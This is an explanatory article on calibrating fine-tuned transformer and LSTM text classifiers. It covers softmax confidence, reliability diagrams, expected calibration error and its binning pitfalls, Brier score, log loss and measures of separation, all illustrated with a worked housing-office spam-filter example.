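# Calibration of fine-tuned transformer and recurrent classifiers: confidence, correctness and high-confidence errors

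## Confidence, correctness and the two families of model

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" or "genuine", and gives each category a probability. It is calibrated if those probabilities match how often its labels are right. For example, a housing office might use a filter that blocks any message it labels spam with a probability above 0.95, without review. A tenant writes: "Please send the payment link again, I want to clear the whole balance today." The filter labels the message spam with a probability of 0.97 and blocks it, so nobody on the staff learns that the tenant tried to pay. This is a high-confidence error, a wrong prediction whose confidence is above the level at which the system acts without review.

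### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of the filter's network produces one raw score for each category. These scores, called logits, can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. For K categories with logits z_1 to z_K, the probability of category k is

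p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose the tenant's message gets a logit of 2.5 for spam and −1.0 for genuine. The exponentials are about 12.18 and 0.37, which add up to 12.55. Spam gets a probability of 12.18 / 12.55 = 0.97, and genuine gets 0.03. Only the gap between the logits matters, so logits of 12.5 and 9.0 would give the same probabilities. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring class 0.73, and a gap of 5 gives it 0.993.

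Confidence is the largest of these probabilities, the one assigned to the predicted label. It is at least 0.5 with two categories and at least 0.1 with ten. Because the softmax divides all the probability among the available categories, a message that fits none of them still gets a label and a confidence, which may be high.

Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, also summarise the probabilities by the gap between the two largest and by entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. With two categories, these measures and the largest probability all rank predictions in the same order from most to least certain. Commercial products use the word "confidence" less consistently. Jev, a model that TypeSafe released in September 2026, returns probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of text, and a separate field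 named "confidence". According to *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), that field is 0 when a multiple-choice answer is evenly split and 1 when one option has all the probability. An even split between two options would therefore show as 0, although the largest probability is 0.5. Anyone testing such a service needs to check which number they have.

### Accuracy, calibration and separation

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition of perfect calibration. Of all the predictions a classifier makes at confidence p, a share p should be right, whatever the value of p:

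P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, 80 out of 100 predictions made with 0.8 confidence should be right. No real classifier achieves this exactly, and no finite test can verify it exactly, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share the same value. Testers have to group predictions with similar confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. Guo and colleagues did this and found that the modern networks they tested were mostly overconfident.

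The definition applies to groups of predictions, so a single error doesn't prove that a filter is badly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated filter is wrong on about 3 of every 100 messages that it labels with 0.97 confidence, and the tenant's message could be one of them. If the filter blocks 10,000 messages a month at that level, about 300 of them are genuine. An error rate of 12 in 100 over a large sample of such messages would show that the filter is badly calibrated.

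Calibration is easy to confuse with two other properties:

- Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. A filter that labels 900 of 1,000 messages correctly has an accuracy of 90%, whatever its confidence was.
- Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If the filter labels 200 messages at 0.8, it should be right on 160 of them.
- Separation is how far right predictions receive higher confidence than wrong ones. A filter that gives 0.70 to every right prediction and 0.60 to every wrong one separates them perfectly.

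That last filter is badly calibrated, since it is right on every message at 0.70 and wrong on every message at 0.60. It would still be useful, because a reviewer could catch every error by reading only the messages at 0.60.

Conversely, a perfectly calibrated classifier can give uninformative confidence scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook for practitioners, describes an inbox in which 60% of emails are spam and a filter that gives every email a spam probability of 0.6. The filter is perfectly calibrated because it is right 60% of the time at a confidence of 0.6, but its scores don't help a person decide which emails to check, since every email gets the same one.

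Roitman's second filter gives 500 emails a spam probability of 0.95 and another 500 a probability of 0.05. In the first group 400 are spam, and in the second 200 are. Roitman calls this filter sharp because the first group contains twice as much spam as the second. But a spam probability of 0.05 is a probability of 0.95 for "genuine", so the filter's confidence is 0.95 on all 1,000 emails, and it is right on only 700. Its spam probabilities partly separate spam from genuine mail, but its confidence can't be used to separate its right predictions from its wrong ones.

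In tests of real models, these properties do not always occur together. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), the small open model Gemma-4-E4B had an average confidence of 0.936 but an accuracy of 72.8%, a gap of about 21 percentage points. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured separation when Jev judged the quality of other models' answers. A randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 88% of the time on the RewardBench benchmark and 73% of the time on JudgeBench. Neither figure shows whether Jev's verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 were right 90% of the time.

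Vendors can also blur the distinction. In the launch announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which describes separation. A model that is right 60% of the time at 0.9 confidence and 40% of the time at 0.6 would fit this description but be overconfident at both levels.

### How an LSTM and a fine-tuned encoder classify a text

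Most of the evidence on text classifiers comes from two families of network. The older family is recurrent, and its best-known member is the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and combines the embedding with a state, another list of numbers carried forward from the previous step. Learned gates control how much of the old state is kept and how much of the new token is added. After the last token, the state serves as a summary of the text, and a final layer converts it into one logit per category.

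*Detection and Classification of mental illnesses on social media using RoBERTa* (2020) describes a typical LSTM baseline. The model took sequences of 512 tokens and had 100-dimensional embeddings, two stacked LSTM layers and a 256-dimensional state. It was trained for 25 passes over the labelled posts. A network that starts from random values, as many such baselines do, has to learn everything from the labelled examples, including that "balance" and "arrears" tend to appear in similar messages.

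BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, belongs to the other family, the transformers. It processes all the tokens of a text together. In each layer, a mechanism called attention calculates how relevant every token is to every other token, then updates each token's numbers with a weighted mixture from the whole text. In the tenant's message, the representation of "balance" can thus draw on "payment" before it and "today" after it. For classification, the text starts with a special token, whose numbers after the last attention layer represent the whole message. A classification layer converts those numbers into logits. Both families then apply the softmax and take the largest probability, so the same calibration tests apply to both.

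They differ most in how they get their training. BERT's takes place in two stages:

- Pre-training uses large amounts of general text without human labels. As Roitman describes, the procedure hides 15% of the tokens and trains the network to predict them from the words on both sides. BERT also learned to judge whether one passage followed another. The text came from English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of books.
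- Fine-tuning adds a new final layer for one task and continues training on labelled examples of that task. It needs few passes over the data, three in Roitman's recipe for a related encoder.

RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that appears in many calibration studies, keeps BERT's architecture but was pre-trained for longer on more text. The same design can be used for many tasks. For example, the four sentiment classifiers in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) are all variants of BERT, and one of them was fine-tuned on product reviews in six languages to predict a rating from one to five stars.

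Most studies compare an LSTM trained from scratch with a pre-trained transformer, largely for practical reasons. Ulmer and colleagues had about 15,000 English, 4,400 Danish and 12,200 Finnish training sequences, too few to train a transformer from scratch, so they trained only the LSTMs that way and used existing BERT models for each language.

Desai and Durrett (2020) made a similar comparison in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*. Their two baselines, which they list as LSTM-based, had 382,000 and 4 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while BERT and RoBERTa had 110 million each. The baselines started from GloVe, a published set of word embeddings learned from general text, but the rest of each network had no pre-training.

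The transformers and recurrent classifiers in such comparisons differ in architecture, size and amount of training text all at once. If BERT is better calibrated than an LSTM, the difference may have nothing to do with attention. Recurrent networks can also be pre-trained, so a fair test of architecture would compare models of similar size trained on the same text. This confound matters less to someone choosing between two finished classifiers, because they are comparing complete models, not architectures.

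### Where these classifiers work in 2026

Large language models can classify text, but a small classifier is often faster and cheaper. Roitman's survey of applications includes content moderation, where a filter checks each generated response before a user sees it, and customer support, where a classifier sorts tickets by type and urgency and flags sensitive information. In *Joint or Per-Option?*, Stekel (2026) built encoders of 17 million to 1 billion parameters for choices of this kind. The smallest processed a typical request in about 14 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Stekel also found that the models were overconfident on tasks absent from their training data.

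Since September 2026, developers have also had access to many new "decision models", which take a text and a question with fixed answer options and return a probability for each option. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, recommends one of these models, Jev, for detecting spam, suggesting labels and setting priorities, but notes the drawback that it gives no reason when it marks a message as spam. The user then has little information besides the probability.

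Microsoft released a competitor in October, a 9-billion-parameter language model further trained for routing, classification and verification (Srivastava, *Microsoft-Decision-1*, 2026). It released version 1.1 on November 18 (Microsoft, 2026).

Decision models often work beside a larger system. In Microsoft's *Hypercharging Work IQ with Decision APIs* (2026), such a model chooses which of three tools should handle a workplace question before any tool runs. On 13 test questions, the median response time was 5.6 seconds with this routing and 22.3 seconds when the most general tool handled every question. A confident mistake by the router sends the question to the wrong tool.

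Not all of these products are small, and *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) notes that Jev's exact architecture is unknown. But they return the same kind of output as a fine-tuned BERT classifier, so the same tests of calibration and separation apply.

### Confidence in words

A language model that writes text can also be asked how sure it is, and researchers call a reply such as "95%" verbalised confidence. A classifier calculates its softmax confidence, such as 0.97, directly from the logits of the competing labels. The language model generates "95%" as more text, so the figure need not equal the probability the model gave to its original answer.

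Language models use a softmax to choose each token from their whole vocabulary. Deriving a confidence in an answer from it is awkward, because the same answer can be worded in many ways and the probability is divided among them. An alternative is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Roitman calculates that estimating a probability to within 0.10, with 95% certainty, can take 97 runs, and to within 0.05 can take 385.

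The evidence is mixed on whether a calculated probability is more trustworthy than a written one. *JEV versus LLMs* cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and two early Claude models, in which written confidence was often better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated answers. In some cases it halved the calibration error.

*Jev in Medicine* (2026), a more recent test, supports the opposite conclusion. It compared Jev's probabilities with the written confidence of GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, on medical questions. GPT-6 Sol made 237 errors and Jev made 346, but 180 of GPT-6 Sol's errors had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 48 of Jev's. A system that acted without review on answers at or above that threshold would have acted on almost four times as many errors with GPT-6 Sol, even though it was the more accurate model.

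*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found the opposite pattern on its own tasks, where the written confidence of some language models had a lower median calibration error than Jev's probabilities. Both studies compare different models as well as different kinds of confidence, so neither can isolate the effect of having a model write down its confidence. Tian and colleagues' study comes closer because it took both kinds of confidence from the same models, but those models are now several generations old.

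Calibration depends as much on the data as on where the probability comes from. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* found Jev's multiple-choice probabilities well calibrated. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) tested Jev and several other models on judging whether documents were relevant to a search, and none produced probabilities calibrated against human assessors' judgments.

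## Measuring calibration across confidence bins

A bin is a group of predictions with similar confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9. Whether a classifier counts as well calibrated depends partly on how testers choose the bins and average the results.

### From held-out data to a reliability diagram

Suppose the housing office wants to test its spam filter before it switches on automatic blocking. It would take these steps:

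1. Set aside labelled messages that played no part in training the filter, choosing between versions of it or adjusting its confidence.
2. Run the finished filter on them. For each message, record the confidence and whether the label was right (1) or wrong (0).
3. Sort the records into bins by confidence.
4. In each bin, calculate the accuracy (the share of 1s) and the mean confidence.
5. Plot accuracy against mean confidence to make a reliability diagram, and write the number of predictions beside each point.

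If the filter were perfectly calibrated, the points would lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. The filter is overconfident in bins where the point falls below the diagonal, because accuracy is lower than confidence there, and underconfident in bins where the point falls above it. The two are easy to confuse, and Wang's survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) reverses them.

The counts matter because, as Guo and colleagues point out, a reliability diagram does not show the share of predictions in each bin. A point based on five messages therefore looks the same as one based on 5,000.

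Here are invented results for 1,000 messages. The gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Errors | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 20 | 0.46–0.74 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 28 | 0.49–0.71 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 27 | 0.61–0.79 |
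| 0.8–0.9 | 140 | 0.85 | 0.75 | +0.10 | 35 | 0.68–0.82 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 650 | 0.98 | 0.92 | +0.06 | 52 | 0.90–0.94 |

The filter classifies 838 of the 1,000 messages correctly, an accuracy of 83.8%. Of its 162 errors, 52 are in the top bin. The office plans to block spam above 0.95 confidence, but this threshold falls inside the top bin, so the table doesn't show how many of the 52 errors are above it. Splitting the bin at 0.95 would give that number.

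The mean confidence of a bin can differ from its midpoint. The top bin's midpoint is 0.95, but its predictions cluster near 1 and average 0.98. Comparing accuracy with the midpoint would give a gap of 0.03 instead of 0.06.

### Expected and maximum calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average of the gaps, ignoring their signs, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

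ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, n is the total, and the sum runs over all bins. For the filter, the five terms are 0.0025, 0.0035, 0.0045, 0.0140 and 0.0390, which add up to 0.0635. Confidence therefore differs from accuracy by about six percentage points on average. The top bin contributes 61% of the total because it contains most of the predictions, although its gap is smaller than that of the 0.8–0.9 bin.

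ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so it helps to report overall mean confidence and accuracy too. The filter's mean confidence is 0.8965, which is 0.0585 above its accuracy. Nearly all of its calibration error is overconfidence.

Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 for the filter. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case may matter more than the average, but they also note that it is very sensitive to the choice of bins and works poorly on small test sets. In their results, one image classifier had an ECE of 0.54% after correction but a maximum error of 72.64%. The bin responsible held at most 74 of the 10,000 test images, because a fuller bin with that gap would have pushed the ECE above 0.54%. *Socrates Loss* (2026) omits the measure because bins with few examples can distort it so much.

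### How much the bins can show

Each accuracy in the table is an estimate from a limited sample. For an accuracy a in a bin of n_b predictions, an approximate 95% interval is

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n_b).

In the top bin, this gives an error rate of 8%, plus or minus 2 percentage points. In the lowest bin, the accuracy is 60%, plus or minus 14 points. The filter's mean confidence in that bin is 0.55, which is well inside the interval, so the result isn't clear evidence of underconfidence. Only the two highest bins have intervals that exclude their mean confidence. The test is good evidence of overconfidence above 0.8 but is inconclusive below that.

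The formula is unreliable in small bins where nearly all predictions are right or nearly all are wrong. If all 20 predictions in a bin are right, it gives an interval of zero width. A method designed for these cases, such as the Wilson interval, is safer. The formula also assumes that messages are independent, but a test set with 50 near-copies of one scam contains less information than its size suggests.

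Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, used the bootstrap to get a 90% interval around the calibration error itself. They drew 1,000 samples with replacement from their test predictions and recalculated the error for each. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval for the squared form of the error from its approximately normal distribution in large samples.

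### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

The table uses equal-width bins, each covering 0.1 of the confidence scale. Guo and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into 15 equal-width bins, and many later studies have done the same. With two classes, confidence cannot be below 0.5, so only eight of those 15 bins can contain predictions.

Equal-mass bins, which *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) calls adaptive, each contain the same number of predictions. With five such bins, each would hold 200 of the filter's predictions. Three would lie entirely above 0.9, showing the top of the scale in much more detail. The lowest would stretch from 0.5 to somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8, mixing messages on which the filter may behave differently.

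The evidence favours equal-mass bins over equal-width bins. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated predictions that resembled the output of ten image classifiers but had a known calibration error. Equal-mass bins gave estimates closer to the true value, on average. The image classifiers made most of their predictions with high confidence, so equal-width binning left the lower bins nearly empty and their accuracies unreliable. Text classifiers whose confidence clusters near 1 should have the same problem.

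### Choosing the number of bins

With too few bins, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. Merging the filter's two lowest bins gives 120 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.608 and an accuracy of 0.60. The separate bins had opposite gaps of 0.05, but the merged bin has a gap of only 0.008, so the ECE drops from 0.0635 to 0.0585 although no prediction has changed.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out inside a bin that looks informative. Suppose that half of the 650 predictions in the top bin have a confidence of 0.96 and are all right, while the other half have a confidence that rounds to 1.00 and are right 84% of the time. The bin as a whole still has a mean confidence of 0.98, an accuracy of 0.92 and a gap of 0.06. But the average absolute gap of the two halves is 0.10, and all 52 errors have a confidence close to 1.

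Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning never raises the measured calibration error. They also tested an image classifier whose confidence they had already corrected. With 15 bins, its calibration error on ImageNet appeared to be about 0.02, but with more bins it was at least twice that.

With too many bins, each contains few predictions, so its accuracy varies by chance. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes both this sampling error in the bin averages and the errors concealed within bins. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) describes choosing the number of bins as a trade-off between the two.

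Researchers have proposed several rules:

- *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) uses 15 equal-mass bins, or n/25 rounded down if that is smaller, so that every bin has at least 25 predictions. A test set of 200 would get eight bins.
- Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive a number that minimises their bound on the estimation bias. It grows with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as much data justifies only twice as many bins.
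- Roelofs and colleagues propose a "monotonic sweep". It starts with two equal-mass bins and keeps adding more for as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next.

Large test sets allow much finer bins. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 100 equal-mass bins on ImageNet, which still left about 400 images in each.

Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins depends on the sample size, the spread of confidence and the true pattern of miscalibration, which the tester does not know in advance. A sensible precaution is to calculate the expected calibration error with several bin counts and report how much it changes.

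### Why a perfectly calibrated classifier scores above zero

A perfectly calibrated filter that makes 140 predictions at 0.85 confidence is expected to get 119 right, but chance might produce 115 in one test and 123 in another. ECE takes the absolute value of the gap between accuracy and confidence, so both results count as calibration error and don't cancel out across bins or repeated tests.

Even a perfectly calibrated filter with the bin counts and mean confidences in the table would have an average ECE of about 0.015. With 100 messages in the same proportions, the average would be about 0.05, not far below the miscalibrated filter's 0.0635. A tester can simulate this baseline by keeping the recorded confidences, drawing a random outcome for each prediction (right with a probability of 0.85 if the confidence is 0.85), calculating the ECE and repeating the process many times. An observed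 ECE is evidence of miscalibration only if it is higher than nearly all of the simulated ones.

Even a perfectly calibrated model has some measured calibration error, which grows with the number of bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* calculates that the squared form of ECE for such a model averages about K/(6n), where K is the number of equal-width bins and n is the number of predictions, if predicted probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This error therefore doubles with twice as many bins and halves with twice as many predictions.

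Binned ECE can therefore be too high because of chance or too low because of cancellation. Roelofs and colleagues found that the upward bias is worst for models that are close to perfect calibration, which makes small improvements hard to verify. They also simulated how many predictions it takes to detect miscalibration, allowing a false alarm in 5% of tests. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 predictions, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. Their simulated confidences were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so these figures are a rough guide for a filter whose confidences are mostly near 1.

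A "debiased" estimator from weather forecasting removes some of the bias by subtracting an estimate of sampling noise, a(1 − a)/(n_b − 1), from the squared gap in each bin. For the filter, this correction lowers the square root of the weighted average squared gap from 0.065 to 0.057. The three lowest bins then contribute almost nothing, which fits their wide intervals. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the debiased estimator was more accurate than the monotonic sweep for perfectly calibrated models but less accurate for models with realistic errors.

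### Adaptive and per-class calibration error

ECE uses only the probability of the predicted label and pools all the labels. Suppose the office also uses a classifier that sorts messages by topic. It gives 100 messages a probability of 0.9 for "repairs", and 99 of them are about repairs. It gives another 100 a probability of 0.9 for "complaints", and 81 of them are complaints. Overall, 90% of the 200 labels are correct, so the pooled gap is zero even though each topic has a gap of 0.09.

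Nixon and colleagues propose two ways to measure calibration separately for each class. For every class k, the tester takes the probability that the classifier assigns to that class for every text, including texts for which it predicted another class. In each bin, the tester compares the mean probability of class k with the share of texts that truly belong to class k.

Static calibration error does this with equal-width bins, weights them by their counts and averages the result over the K classes:

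SCE = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_b (n_bk / n) × |frequency_bk − probability_bk|.

Adaptive calibration error (ACE) uses R equal-mass bins for each class, so it needs no weights:

ACE = (1/(K × R)) Σ_k Σ_r |frequency_rk − probability_rk|.

The choice of measure can change how effective a correction appears. When Nixon and colleagues applied a common correction method to an ImageNet classifier, its ECE fell by more than three-quarters, from 0.067 to 0.015. A per-class version of the same measure fell by only about a fifth, from 0.224 to 0.181.

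Per-class measures can mislead when there are many classes, because most of the probabilities are then close to zero, and thousands of tiny, roughly correct values can outweigh the few that matter. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a cut-off such as 0.01. Measures with the same name may also be calculated differently. According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), a widely used program calculates "static calibration error" by pooling the classes, contrary to the original definition.

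### Brier score and log loss

A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. If the filter always reported a confidence of 0.838, equal to its accuracy, its ECE would be zero. Khalifa, Mozer and colleagues (2022), in *Layer-Stack Temperature Scaling*, give an example with four data points in which a model that labels all four correctly has a worse ECE than a clearly inferior model. The Brier score and log loss avoid this problem, and neither needs bins.

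The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, which is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses this form. At 0.98 confidence, the squared difference is 0.0004 for a right prediction and 0.96 for a wrong one. If every prediction had the mean confidence of its bin, the filter's Brier score would be 0.126.

Kumar and colleagues describe the Brier score as the sum of squared calibration error and a "sharpness" term. For the filter, the gaps between confidence and accuracy contribute 0.004, and the mixture of right and wrong predictions within each bin contributes 0.122, for a total of 0.126. The second term shrinks when the classifier becomes more accurate or more clearly separates its right predictions from its wrong ones, a separation that AUROC measures. A filter with a constant confidence of 0.838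 would have a Brier score of 0.136, so the original filter is better by Brier score but worse by ECE.

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports the Brier score beside ECE because the Brier score avoids the problem of sparse bins, but cautions that it reflects accuracy as well as calibration. A model can have a better Brier score simply because it makes fewer errors.

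The scale of the Brier score also varies between studies. Some studies add up the squared differences over all classes, which doubles the two-class value to 0.252. Khalifa and colleagues use a formula that gives exactly 1 less than this sum, so the same predictions would score −0.748.

Log loss, or negative log-likelihood, is the mean of −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true label. In a two-class task, a wrong prediction with confidence 0.98 leaves 0.02 for the true label, so its loss is 3.91. At 0.998 the loss rises to 6.21, while the squared error used in the Brier score rises only from 0.960 to 0.996. The filter's log loss is about 0.436. Its 52 errors in the top bin account for 47% of that and 40% of its Brier score.

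Log loss is useful for finding confident errors because it penalizes them heavily, but this sensitivity can also make the result unstable. A wrong prediction with a confidence of exactly 1 makes the log loss infinite. Software usually prevents this by replacing zero probabilities with a tiny positive number, and the choice of number can affect the comparison between classifiers.

The expected values of both scores are lowest when the classifier reports the true probabilities. Statisticians call such measures proper scores.

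### Giving more weight to confident errors

ECE treats a five-point gap the same at every confidence level. At 0.55, the gap means an error rate of 50% instead of the expected 45%. At 0.95, it means 10% instead of 5%, which is twice the expected rate. In the filter's top bin, the expected error rate is 2% and the actual rate is 8%, four times as high.

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, therefore propose the Calibrated Size Ratio. To calculate it, the tester sums 1/(1 − confidence) over all errors and divides by the total number of predictions. The ratio is about 1 for a calibrated classifier and higher for one that is overconfident in its errors. The bins' mean confidences give the filter a ratio of about 3.1, which means a calibrated filter would need a test set that many times as large to produce these errors. The top bin contributes 2.6 of the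 3.1.

One extreme error can dominate the ratio. Among 1,000 predictions, a single error at 0.99999 adds 100 to it, whereas changing one prediction from right to wrong alters the ECE by at most 0.001. The authors see this as evidence that a low ECE does not rule out dangerous overconfidence. The ratio can also depend on one mislabelled test message, so a tester who finds a high value should read the messages that produced it.

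Nixon and colleagues observe that neural network predictions usually cluster near the top of the confidence scale, as the filter's do, and the top one or two bins then determine most of the ECE. For neural classifiers, this casts doubt on Martin-Maroto and colleagues' further claim that ECE mostly reflects low-confidence predictions because they are the most numerous.

### Measuring calibration without bins

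Several methods avoid fixed bins. Some smooth accuracy along the confidence scale, weighting nearby predictions more than distant ones, but the tester has to choose how much to smooth. Roelofs and colleagues found that one such method had the lowest bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the highest for realistic ones.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, use a second model to estimate calibration error. In a two-class task, the procedure works as follows:

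1. Divide the test predictions into five parts.
2. Train a recalibrator on four of them. This is a small model that takes the classifier's probability and predicts how often the outcome really occurs.
3. On the fifth part, use the recalibrator only to decide whether each probability is too high or too low.
4. If it is too high, record the probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). If it is too low, record the outcome minus the probability.
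5. Repeat until each part has been the fifth one, then average the recorded values.

If the recalibrator is always right about whether confidence is too high or too low, the average matches the true calibration error, apart from sampling noise. Mistakes lower the average, so the method tends to underestimate calibration error, whereas ordinary ECE tends to overestimate it in small samples. Recording the "too high" and "too low" cases separately also splits the error into overconfidence and underconfidence.

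Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 two-class and 168 multiclass classifiers of tabular data, using simulated labels so that they knew the true calibration error. For two classes, most estimators fitted and evaluated on the same predictions overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. But on the usual absolute measure, the default V-ECE was statistically tied with plain ECE using 15 equal-mass bins, which is simpler. V-ECE had a clearer advantage with three or more classes, where it was the most accurate of the five estimators tested.

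*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, from September 2026, needs neither bins nor a second model. The tester sorts the predictions by their predicted probability Z. For each one, the residual is the outcome Y, which is 1 or 0, minus Z. The measure, rankECE, multiplies the residuals of neighbours in the sorted list and averages the products:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (Y_i − Z_i) × (Y_{i+1} − Z_{i+1}), for i from 1 to n − 1.

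Neighbours have almost the same predicted probability but independent outcomes. If the model is calibrated, each residual averages zero, and so does the product of two neighbours' residuals. If the model is overconfident by 0.06 in that region, both residuals average −0.06 and their product averages 0.0036. Random variation inflates a squared gap within a bin, but it averages out of this product because the outcomes are independent.

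The paper proves that the expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error and, with at least four predictions, is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model. The shortfall is small unless the true error rises and falls many times along the probability scale.

The method also worked well on real text classifiers. The researchers tested four BERT-type sentiment models on repeated samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews, drawn from a set of 50,000 Amazon reviews. For all four models, rankECE was much closer than binned estimates to a reference value calculated from the full set. Using ten bins worked well for two of the models but inconsistently for the other two, and using one bin for every 20 reviews persistently overestimated the calibration error. The reference value was itself a debiased binned estimate, so the test cannot establish how close rankECE came to the exact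 error.

RankECE is on a squared scale, so the filter would have an expected rankECE of about 0.004 alongside its ordinary ECE of 0.0635. It is also noisy at this sample size. For a perfectly calibrated filter with the same confidences, rankECE would typically vary by about 0.0035 either side of zero, so a result of 0.004 from 1,000 messages would be weak evidence of miscalibration. Comparing mean confidence with accuracy is much more decisive here, because the filter's errors nearly all go in the same direction.

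### Mistakes that produce wrong numbers

*Calibrated Selective Classification* describes two correct ways to pair probabilities with outcomes. In a two-class task, the tester can compare the probability of the positive class, such as spam, with whether the message is spam. With any number of classes, the tester can compare the largest probability with whether the predicted label is right. Comparing the spam probability with whether the predicted label is right mixes the two methods and gives a meaningless result.

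Suppose a good spam filter gives half of the messages a spam probability of 0.02 and the other half 0.98, and 98% of its labels in each half are correct. The mistaken calculation uses the spam probability as the confidence, so the messages labelled "genuine" have a confidence of 0.02, an accuracy of 0.98 and a gap of 0.96. Those labelled "spam" have no gap. The ECE is therefore 0.48, and it would approach 0.5 as the filter neared perfection. If half of the labels in each bin of the worked example were "genuine", the same mistake would raise its ECE from 0.0635 to about 0.40.

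If a two-class reliability diagram plots accuracy on its vertical axis, points below 0.5 on its horizontal axis are a clear sign of this mistake, because the confidence in a predicted label must be at least 0.5. An ECE near 0.5 beside a high accuracy in a published table should raise the same suspicion.

Another mistake is to measure calibration on data used for fitting. Large networks can learn to classify almost all of their training examples correctly with a confidence close to 1, so their ECE on those examples is close to zero even if they are poorly calibrated on new messages. Data used to correct the confidence has the same problem in a milder form. Minderer and colleagues fitted the correction on 20% of the ImageNet validation images and measured calibration only on the other 80%. Kumar and colleagues used separate sets to fit the correction, choose the bins and measure the error.

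Comparing ECEs from different studies is risky even when each figure is correct. The bins may differ in number or type, one study may average absolute gaps and another squared ones, and a smaller test set inflates the result more. These differences can change which method looks best. For ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues checked whether choosing a correction method by different calibration measures gave the same choice as using their best estimate of the true error. The choices matched for three classifiers with 15-bin equal-width ECE and for seven with the monotonic sweep. Anyone comparing two classifiers should run both on the same messages, save every confidence and outcome, and recalculate the errors with the same formula and binning rule.

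## Measuring whether confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones

A filter that is right 84% of the time and gives every message a confidence of 0.84 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the errors. Suppose the housing office has time to check 210 of its 1,000 test messages by hand. With constant confidence, staff can only pick messages at random, and they would find about 34 of the 162 errors. The filter in the worked example is less well calibrated, but staff would find 75 errors by checking its 210 least confident predictions.

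A filter that always reports the same confidence can appear better calibrated than a perfectly calibrated filter whose confidence is informative. On 1,000 messages, chance alone would give the constant filter an average ECE of about 0.009, compared with about 0.015 for a perfectly calibrated filter with the worked example's spread of confidence. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that always predicting the average rate gives an expected error at least as low as reporting the true probabilities, on every calibration measure known before that paper. Testers therefore need to measure separation as well as calibration.

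### Mean confidence and the point-biserial correlation

The simplest check is to compare the mean confidence of right and wrong predictions. In the worked example, the 838 right predictions average 0.914 and the 162 wrong ones average 0.803, calculated from each bin's mean confidence. The difference of 0.111 is easy to understand, but its size depends on how much of the confidence scale the classifier uses. A classifier that gave 0.70 to every right prediction and 0.69 to every wrong one would separate them perfectly, with a difference of only 0.01.

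The point-biserial correlation takes the spread of confidence into account. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation between confidence and correctness, with a right prediction coded as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

r = (mean confidence if right − mean confidence if wrong) × √(a(1 − a)) / s,

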